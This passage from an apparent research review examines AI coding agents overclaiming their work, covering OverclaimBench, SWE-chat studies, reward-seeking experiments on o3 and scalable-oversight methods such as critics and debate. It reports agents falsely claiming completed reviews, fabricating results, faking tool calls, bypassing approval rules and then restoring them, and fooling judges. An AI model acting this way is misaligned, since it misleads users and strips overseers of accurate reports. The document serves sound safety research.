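| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

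Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because changing the reward changed how misleading the errors were.

Although the programming reward did not measure persuasion, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read. One of them passed only 27% of the full test suite, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the evaluators' first test. On the reading task, the model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but its fabrications were more convincing afterwards. However, the study evaluated short answers and did not examine whether models described their own work truthfully.

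OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, or invented earlier experiences. It suggested that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. In OpenAI's tests, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time when its browsing tools were broken and 87% of the time when a question referred to a missing image. In a sample representative of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when tasks were impossible.

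OpenAI's account is a hypothesis, since the system card doesn't compare versions of o3 trained with better and worse graders. OpenAI adds that models may learn some deception earlier, from human-written text. That explains one commentator's example better than reward does. o3 implied that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. No user would be more satisfied with the slower time, but a person given the same task might truthfully have said they needed a weekend.

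### Learning what graders reward

The models that Wen and colleagues trained could have become more misleading without representing a grader. Højmark and colleagues tested for *reward-seeking*, a more specific tendency, which they measure by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves just like one that pursues the grader's approval.

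The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on this information, so the models had no example to imitate.

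The researchers did this with versions of o3 from early and late in a training run aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. It was also much larger for the late version in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

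Before extending the method to honesty, Højmark and colleagues applied it to harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in four versions of o3. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the results of conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the explanation is simply that later models absorb any invented belief more readily.

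The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before the researchers trained it on any documents. Believing that graders reward completion therefore made it little more dishonest, but most of the dishonesty disappeared when it believed that they reward honesty. The simplest reading is that it already behaved as though graders rewarded completion.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had taught a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to pass coding tests by editing them. When the researchers switched which side preferred a coding style, the original model's use of that style shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while the cheating version's shifted by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so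 the models had learned more than how to edit tests.

These experiments cover one training run of o3 and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. They are still the strongest evidence here that training can produce more than a fixed habit. A reward-seeking agent might stop making false claims once it believed graders would catch them, but perhaps only on tasks where it expected a check.

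### If training never separated doing from claiming

Overclaims could also arise without any reward for a false claim. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a video-game level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's behaviour fits the intended goal throughout training but departs from it in new situations.

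Something similar could happen with agents' reports. Suppose every training task involves reviewing five files, and the agent always reads all five. It could learn to claim a complete review only after completing one, or to end every report with that claim. Both rules produce the same reports and scores during training. The reports differ only when the agent stops early, for example after reading 30 of the 40 tedious files a user asked it to review.

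The two explanations can also combine. Suppose an agent hasn't learned to distinguish complete reviews from incomplete ones. Claiming completeness adds 0.1 to the score in the 90% of runs where the claim is true and subtracts 0.5 in the other 10%. On average, the claim gains 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so training strengthens it even though every false claim loses reward. If only 80% of reviews were complete, the claim would lose 0.02 on average and training would weaken it. With enough incomplete runs, the agent could learn to tell the two situations apart. The payoff inequality therefore isn't enough to predict what an agent learns, because it compares only the reports an agent could make after failing.

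| What to examine | If training rewarded false claims | If training never separated doing from claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the training runs | Some are false and score better than admissions about similar work | Almost all are true |
| A stricter grader for the same training tasks | Agents overclaim less | Little changes |
| Longer training tasks with full checks | Agents overclaim less | Agents overclaim less |
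| Where agents overclaim later | Mostly where training graders could not check | Mostly on tasks longer or more tedious than those in training, even if easy to check |

Developers could distinguish the explanations by finding training runs with unfinished work, comparing each report with its transcript, and checking whether false reports scored better than admissions. They could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that checks every report against the transcript and one with a grader that doesn't, and then give both copies much longer tasks. If both overclaimed equally often, rewarding false reports could not be the main cause. Adding longer, well-checked tasks to training might solve the problem, but it would not reveal the cause.

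The evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues' comparison of flawed and accurate rewards supports the first explanation, though only for short answers. Smyth and colleagues found that agents made false claims about which files they had read, which a program can easily check. This finding is consistent with misgeneralisation, but it is equally consistent with training having rewarded the lies if the graders never ran such a program.

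Developers may be able to predict some of this. *Honesty Is a Race* describes a method for checking, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is unknown whether the method works for open-ended tasks.

### Intent, habit and lack of ability

Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, suspects that the learned heuristics are accompanied by motivated reasoning and by confabulation, where a model gives a plausible explanation that isn't the real one. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts of a task and stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. If an AI reviewer pointed out the gaps, the agent might describe them as future work or a documented limitation, or cite a time limit that didn't exist. These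 excuses often satisfied the reviewer. The agent responded much better when a human user merely hinted that something was missing.

Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded several separate habits. Skipping a difficult part avoids an obvious failure, and finishing early avoids a penalty for length or the risk of being cut off. Together, these habits could look like a plan to deceive even if there was none. He is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks, because models might still carry it over from tasks whose structure rewards it.

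A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it meant to deceive. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature, but invented a "backup refrigerator" and made up a reading for it. In other cases, Apollo found that GPT-5 rationalised its covert actions in some parts of its reasoning and recognised them as deceptive in others. The aim is plainer in other transcripts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, quote a model that, while deciding what to tell a board, reasoned about how to "maximize final reward" and wrote that it wanted to pass.

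The fourth premise doesn't require intent, but intent affects which remedies are likely to work. A fixed habit should persist whether or not the agent expects a check, so developers could find it by testing the agent openly, but a reward-seeking agent might report honestly during the test and overclaim afterwards.

A simpler explanation for much overclaiming is that agents lack ability. On a long task, an agent may lose track of what it has done, misread its results or not notice that something is missing. Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell such failures from misaligned behaviour. If inability were the whole explanation, agents should understate their work about as often as they overstate it, answer direct questions about it badly, and report it more accurately as they become more capable.

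Some evidence suggests this isn't the full explanation. When Greenblatt asks an agent whether it completed all its instructions, it typically says at once that it didn't. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned also had far more information about the state of their work than they had put in their reports. And in Smyth and colleagues' tests, all the files fitted within each model's limit, so the agents could have read everything.

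A model can also fail to use information it has. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) asked models to list the answers they still considered possible before each action. Without further training, they committed to a single answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had just listed several possibilities. Rewarding only the final outcome helped little, while a method that also rewarded accurate beliefs along the way raised accuracy by an average of 17.1%. An agent could likewise overclaim without lying or lacking information, because it didn't consult what it knew when it wrote the report.

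Greenblatt's question could itself also prompt an admission, since asking whether a job is complete suggests that it may not be. Researchers could test this by asking the same question after runs in which the agent did finish. If the agent said no just as often after those runs, its admissions would be weak evidence of what it knew when it wrote the report.

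## Do agents overclaim more when their work is harder to check?

If false claims of success are rewarded more on hard-to-check work, agents should make more of them there. A market analysis is harder to check than a bug fix, but it is also usually longer and more difficult, so comparing an agent's reports on the two wouldn't show whether the difficulty of checking caused any difference in overclaiming. A decisive experiment would use the same tasks and change only the grader's ability to check the work.

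Developers could train two copies of a model, one with a grader that compares each report with the transcript and one with a grader that reads only the report. Researchers would then give both copies new tasks and, in half of the runs, tell them that the user will receive an automatic list of every file the agent opened. If weak grading had taught the second copy a fixed habit of overclaiming, it would overclaim more than the first whether or not it was told about the list. If it had instead learned to seek the grader's approval, it would overclaim mostly when it didn't expect a list.

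To compare easy and hard tasks, researchers would have to count overclaims as a share of failures, not of all runs. Suppose an agent fails 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and hides half of its failures on both. Its reports are then misleading in 10% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard ones, although it is no less honest about hard tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of failures hidden, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 385 failures in each group.

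Earlier experiments cover only parts of this design. Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed graders reward, but not how well graders could check the work. Wen and colleagues compared flawed and accurate rewards, and Su tested incentive wording, but neither study measured whether models described their own work truthfully.

### OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues, is designed so that one kind of claim is easy to check, and it measures how often agents make that claim falsely. Each agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on releasing a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519). Agents are asked to report how they scoped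 their review, and nothing in the prompts instructs or pressures them to lie.

The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' coding tools, while the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

A program listed the files that each agent had touched, counting a file if even one of its unique lines had appeared in the agent's tool results. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared this list with the agent's final message and saved report. It labelled an incomplete review an overclaim if the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full and at least one of them was untouched. It labelled the review an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, and an omission if the agent did neither. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions together "misleading".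 They had Claude judge every incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a review was an overclaim or an omission.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of these incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and didn't mention the untouched files in 27.5%. They admitted the omission in the remaining 19.6%.

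Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 told a user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. Reports that misled by omission were often worded more carefully. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but left out that it had not looked inside 85 of them. In one of the clearest admissions, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread proofs the main gap in its review.

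A user could not safely rely on an agent's claim of full coverage. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed full coverage in 409 others. Even if every agent that touched all the files had said so, only 47% of the claims would have been true. Counting a claim as true when the agent touched every file is also lenient, because 17.8% of the runs that met this standard covered less than half of the lines.

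To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and counted how many each review missed.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
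| Left files untouched and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read all the evidence, not because they falsely claimed they had. They reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and only 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap in their reading missed the most, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But their readers at least knew that someone still had to check the unread files.

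Models that read a file did not always check it honestly either. The researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. In those runs it reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page, but they don't treat this as established. The claim that every step is justified is a quality claim, and a reader would have to go through the proof to refute it.

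### False claims that were easy to catch

The high rate of false claims about files is evidence against the idea that agents overclaim only when their work is hard to check, because claims about files are easy to check. It doesn't refute the third premise, since claims that are easy to check may still go unchecked.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A user who picked one proof at random and asked whether Sonnet 5 had opened it would have exposed the false claim 239 times out of 240. The same check would catch an agent that had opened 95% of the files only one time in 20. An agent that weighed its chances of getting caught should therefore overclaim much less when it has read little. The similar rates look more like a habit of ending reports in a certain way than a response to that risk.

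In a separate experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on honesty about incomplete reviews within either family. In the main experiment, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim (9.8%) but didn't mention the gap in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews, so a test that counted only false statements would have made it look unusually honest.

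OpenAI had tried rewarding its earlier model gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The benchmark's tasks were feasible, so the models could have learned to admit that a task was impossible without learning to admit that they had stopped early.

The separate experiment also showed why the choice of denominator matters. The researchers required the main agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents (further copies of a model that work on its behalf) in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited this in the other half. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the share of all runs with an explicit overclaim fell from 34.5% to 16.3%. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which a developer who looked only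 at the rate across all runs would miss.

The rise came from the Claude models, whose share went from 65% to 88%, while the GPT models were already close to 100%. One possible reason is that a main agent finds it harder to check what its subagents read than what it read itself. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The reviews that remained incomplete after delegation may also have been unusual, so the rise doesn't prove that delegation made any agent less honest.

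### Overclaims in real coding sessions

Two studies examined tasks set by users rather than benchmark designers. Both used SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to record their logs and publish them with their code. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports on the agent's own work. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57 of those.

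To classify the types of claim, the study used a different set of reports, in which a user had challenged a statement and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims the researchers could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In 110 cases the agent called something complete when a required part was missing, in 71 it promised that the software would handle a condition that it didn't, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit or a narrow test, as proof that a feature worked. The other categories were misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%). A few claims belonged to more than one category.

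Many of these agents had done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the user's pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the changes never reached the pull request. Another agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. The interface still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

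Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what the action had changed. The number could be this low because agents are more careful with claims that are easy to check. But agents may also make many more statements about success than about individual actions, and a user is more likely to notice a broken feature than a false account of which files the agent read. Comparing the error rates would also require knowing how many true claims of each kind agents made.

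Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent responses and tool use. The median was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32. These times exclude the gaps before each user message, when the user might have been reading or testing. They also include repairs that the user would have needed even if the first report had been honest, so they do not measure only the time lost to false reporting. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages in other sessions, but broken software would annoy users even if the agent described it truthfully.

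Zhang's study for Transluce drew its 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own coding work. An AI judge looked for overselling, meaning agent messages that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was materially better, more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. It found some overselling in 34.7% of the public SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

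A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if untested code went into production. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions about a project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a case that wasn't severe, an agent listed a new navigation link, which the user could check at a glance, under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link.

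### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reviews | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reviews | All 1,140 runs | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 public reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Sessions with any overselling | 4,788 public sessions | 34.7% |
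| Zhang | Sessions with any overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 5.7% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 public sessions | 1.8% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. OverclaimBench's 80.4% rate covers only incomplete reviews, and it falls to 54.6% when complete reviews are included. The studies of real sessions don't report how often the work was incomplete, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate from them. If half of the public sessions contained a significant failure or gap, for example, a 35% rate of overselling would mean that agents oversold their work in about 70% of those sessions.

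The severity threshold accounts for another large part of the difference. Only about one in 19 of the public sessions with overselling met Zhang's standard for a severe case. In 1,000 sessions like these, we would expect the agent to oversell its work in nearly 350, with about 18 of those severe. The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about blatant or harmful deception, but less so about whether users can trust an agent when it says it is done.

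The two studies of SWE-chat reached similar totals, 37.2% and 34.7%, but the agreement is partly luck because they counted different things. Zhang's judge examined everything the agent told the user during a session, while Yang and colleagues examined one report. But Yang and colleagues also counted faulty technical explanations, and Zhang's judge ignored claims that wouldn't mislead a reasonable user about anything important.

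The same judge assessed the public sessions and Transluce's own, so differences in method can't explain the sixfold gap between them. But the users, tasks, models and instructions were all different. Transluce's staff may have set clearer tasks, used newer models or done work that was easier to check. Overselling appeared in 62.2% of the public sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of those with Claude Opus 4.7, but Zhang warns against comparing models on this data because users don't assign them to tasks at random.

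OverclaimBench also made gaps more likely by design. Its scenarios involved large collections with evidence scattered across files. The developers refined these scenarios by testing Claude Opus on them, which may have made them unusually difficult for that family of models. Many ordinary coding sessions, by contrast, consist of small changes that an agent can easily finish.

### When agents weaken the check

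Agents can also change how hard their work is to check, although the argument and the ideal experiment both treat this difficulty as a property of the task. Zhang measured this separately as *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a review process without the user's permission. The judge found it in 14.7% of the public sessions and rated it severe in 1.9%. In one case, an agent removed the rule that another person had to approve its changes, merged them into the main version of the program and then restored the rule, so anyone who looked at the settings afterwards would have found it in place.

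Agents often described such steps as pragmatic, especially when they considered a change small. They also often said that failing tests were unrelated to their work, but rarely checked. A few users can strongly affect these figures. Almost half of the severe cases came from one person, perhaps because their instructions contained many explicit review rules for an agent to break.

Expecting a check may even lead an agent to tamper with the evidence. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tested ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents were trying to beat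 a test rather than reporting on work for a user, and their behaviour was far more extreme than ordinary overselling. But if an experiment told agents they would be checked and then used their transcripts to measure honesty, this kind of tampering could make them appear more honest.

### One researcher's experience with hard-to-check work

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research contains the most direct observations of hard-to-check work. He writes that agents oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program. He almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

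The agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task. This is more informative than a comparison between projects, because the model, the user and the instructions stay the same within a task. Readers often couldn't immediately tell whether an agent had finished those parts, but the agents may have skipped them only because they were hard to do.

In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while it waits for another. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

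At least one of his examples involved work that was easy to check. An agent ran a script to set up some new computers, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done. He discovered the problem as soon as he tried to use the machines.

Greenblatt also saw frequent cheating on very hard tasks that had no clean scoring program. On some kinds of task, agents cheated well over half the time, though he isn't sure how widely this applies. He saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he can't tell how much of the change came from the model, because he began giving agents more of the tasks that seem to invite cheating at about the time he switched.

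He acknowledges other limits of this evidence. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods and pushes them close to the edge of their abilities, so he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see fewer problems. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less. He didn't count successes and failures by type of task, so his essay can suggest that verifiability matters but can't measure how much.

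In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, on tasks as difficult for future models as his own tasks were for the models of the time. He was less confident about progress on overselling than on agents stopping early for no good reason. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work on which human experts often disagree and programs can't help. If overselling became rare on checkable tasks but stayed common on similarly difficult tasks that are hard to check, that would be good evidence for the argument.

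### Difficulty, length and verifiability

Agents can overclaim more often when a task is difficult, long or hard to verify, and the tasks people most want to delegate are often all three. Difficult tasks give an agent more failures to conceal, and when work is hard to verify, people are less likely to catch a false claim. A longer task takes more effort to finish but no more effort to report as complete.

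The evidence that agents overclaim more on difficult tasks is suggestive. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks. But cheating on a task isn't the same as misreporting it, and difficult tasks are often long, so length may explain the finding instead.

OverclaimBench suggests that length may matter. It uses large file collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce incomplete, misleading reviews. A program could check claims about files just as easily in both, so something other than verifiability must have made the difference. However, the paper mentions this as a reason for its design and gives no rates for the simpler collections, which also differed in more than size.

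The files in the security audit took up only 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Yet in one run, Claude Fable 5 opened only 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code, and missed all four planted defects. The tedium of the task, or a learned preference for finishing early, would explain that run better than a lack of space in the context window.

The evidence for verifiability itself is the weakest, since it consists mainly of Greenblatt's experience and the types of claim that users happened to challenge. A modified OverclaimBench could test all three causes. Researchers could vary the number of files, how subtle the defects are, and whether agents know that the user will receive a list of the files they opened. Each run would combine one setting of each, so every run would count toward all three comparisons. If the runs were independent,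 about 770 incomplete reviews, split evenly, would be enough to detect a rise in overclaiming from 50% to 60% from any one cause, and the original benchmark produced 774 such reviews.

The list of opened files would affect only claims about actions. To test claims about quality, researchers could tell some agents that an expert will examine every conclusion and others that nobody will. The planted defects would let them identify false assurances in both groups, including those that an ordinary user could not practically check.

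## Can stronger verifiers keep pace with stronger agents?

The fifth premise is that verification doesn't improve fast enough to cancel the incentive to overclaim. An agent gains from false claims of success only while the rate at which graders catch them is below a threshold, which depends on the rewards and penalties and not on the length of the task. Scalable oversight aims to keep the catch rate above that threshold as tasks get longer, which would remove the incentive.

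### A race between task length and reading

In the earlier example, a verifier reads 20 random steps of a 40-step run with one false step, so its catch rate is 0.5. Suppose the run's length doubles every 3.6 months, one reported pace for METR's time horizon, while the number of steps the verifier can read doubles every 7.2 months. After a year, the run would be about ten times as long, at 403 steps, but the verifier could read only about three times as many steps, or 63. Its catch rate would fall to about 0.16.

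In general, if length doubles every T months and reading every V months, the catch rate after t months is

d(t) = d₀ × 2^(t/V − t/T).

With these numbers, the catch rate halves every 7.2 months. With the rewards used earlier and a penalty equal to the reward for success, the agent starts to gain from false claims after about ten weeks, when the catch rate drops below 0.4. After a year, the developer would need a penalty of about 4.1 to deter false claims, compared with 0.6 at the start.

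Few verifiers would choose steps at random, though. Suppose software flags a fifth of the steps as suspicious, and the false step is among them 80% of the time. A verifier that reads only flagged steps would have four times the catch rate of one that chooses at random. Its catch rate after a year would be 0.63, higher than at the start. But a single improvement like this delays the decline by only about 14 months. To hold the catch rate steady, the software would have to halve the share of steps it flags every 7.2 months without missing more false steps.

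Verifiers can also become more skilled. In the example, the verifier always recognises the false step when it reads it. If it instead recognised only 60% of the false steps it read at first, improving to 100% would raise the catch rate by two-thirds, enough to offset about five months of decline. Recognition could not improve beyond that, while agents might get better at making false steps look right.

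*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models the race between capability, A, and oversight, S, more formally. As capability rises, developers move a growing share of research labour, θ, into oversight, enough to prevent a capability explosion. Oversight improves at the rate dS/dt = θA/S, so each advance makes the next one harder. If A grows exponentially, S eventually grows at half the rate, and S/A shrinks towards zero. The paper assumes rather than shows that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. It suggests measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder, as well as its funding.

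The outcome of the simpler race depends on who does the reading. If people do all of it and their hours don't increase, the catch rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in a year. If AI models do it and their reading grows as fast as the agents' output, the catch rate stays at 0.5. It is then an open question whether AI models read well enough for the added volume to be as useful as it appears.

### AI critics

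An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists possible flaws, so a person or another model can check those instead of a random sample.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI researchers trained. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. Because the programmers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

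CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to list more bugs of both kinds, real and imaginary. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

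The models are long out of date, but later work has found a similar trade-off. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge saw only the answer and the stronger model's defence of it, much as a grader might see only an agent's work and its final report. The tasks were programming problems and abstract visual puzzles with known answers.

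The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the work less once they had the critic's opinion, relying on it instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could check whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge still checks the work. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument used more compute without improving the verdicts.

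A critic that helps evaluate existing work might fail once developers train an agent to get past it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model with fixed parameters as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also learned to play a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

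Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, whose scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers. Adding a critic raised it to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between them. That gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more on tasks without an answer key, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

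This is the strongest evidence here that a verifier can keep up with an agent under training pressure, but the result depended on careful design. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, although letting the solver reply largely made up for the weaker judge. Using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

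In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. This challenges the idea that verification is easy because checking is easier than doing. A strong critic may detect that an agent's claim is false and still be unable to show this to the grader whose score counts.

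### Splitting the work into parts

If a job is too long to check as a whole, a judge can check its parts. Suppose a run of 400 steps is correct only if both halves are correct. A critic that knows where the mistake is can point to one half, then to half of that, until a single step remains for the judge to check after nine rounds. A run of 4,000 steps takes only twelve rounds. The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so the judge could easily keep up even if tasks became ten times longer every year.

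*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

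Without a critic that can locate the mistake, a grader has to check every part, and false alarms add up. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good parts, a flawless job with 400 parts has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. The grader then has to investigate each alarm, which brings back much of the work that splitting the job was supposed to avoid.

A grader who checks each section of a report separately can also miss contradictions between sections. In a market analysis, for example, every figure can be correct while one section assumes rising interest rates and another assumes falling ones. Kenton and colleagues also tried making their model set out its solutions in numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than before and then declined quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

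### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a form of oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and break the dispute into smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

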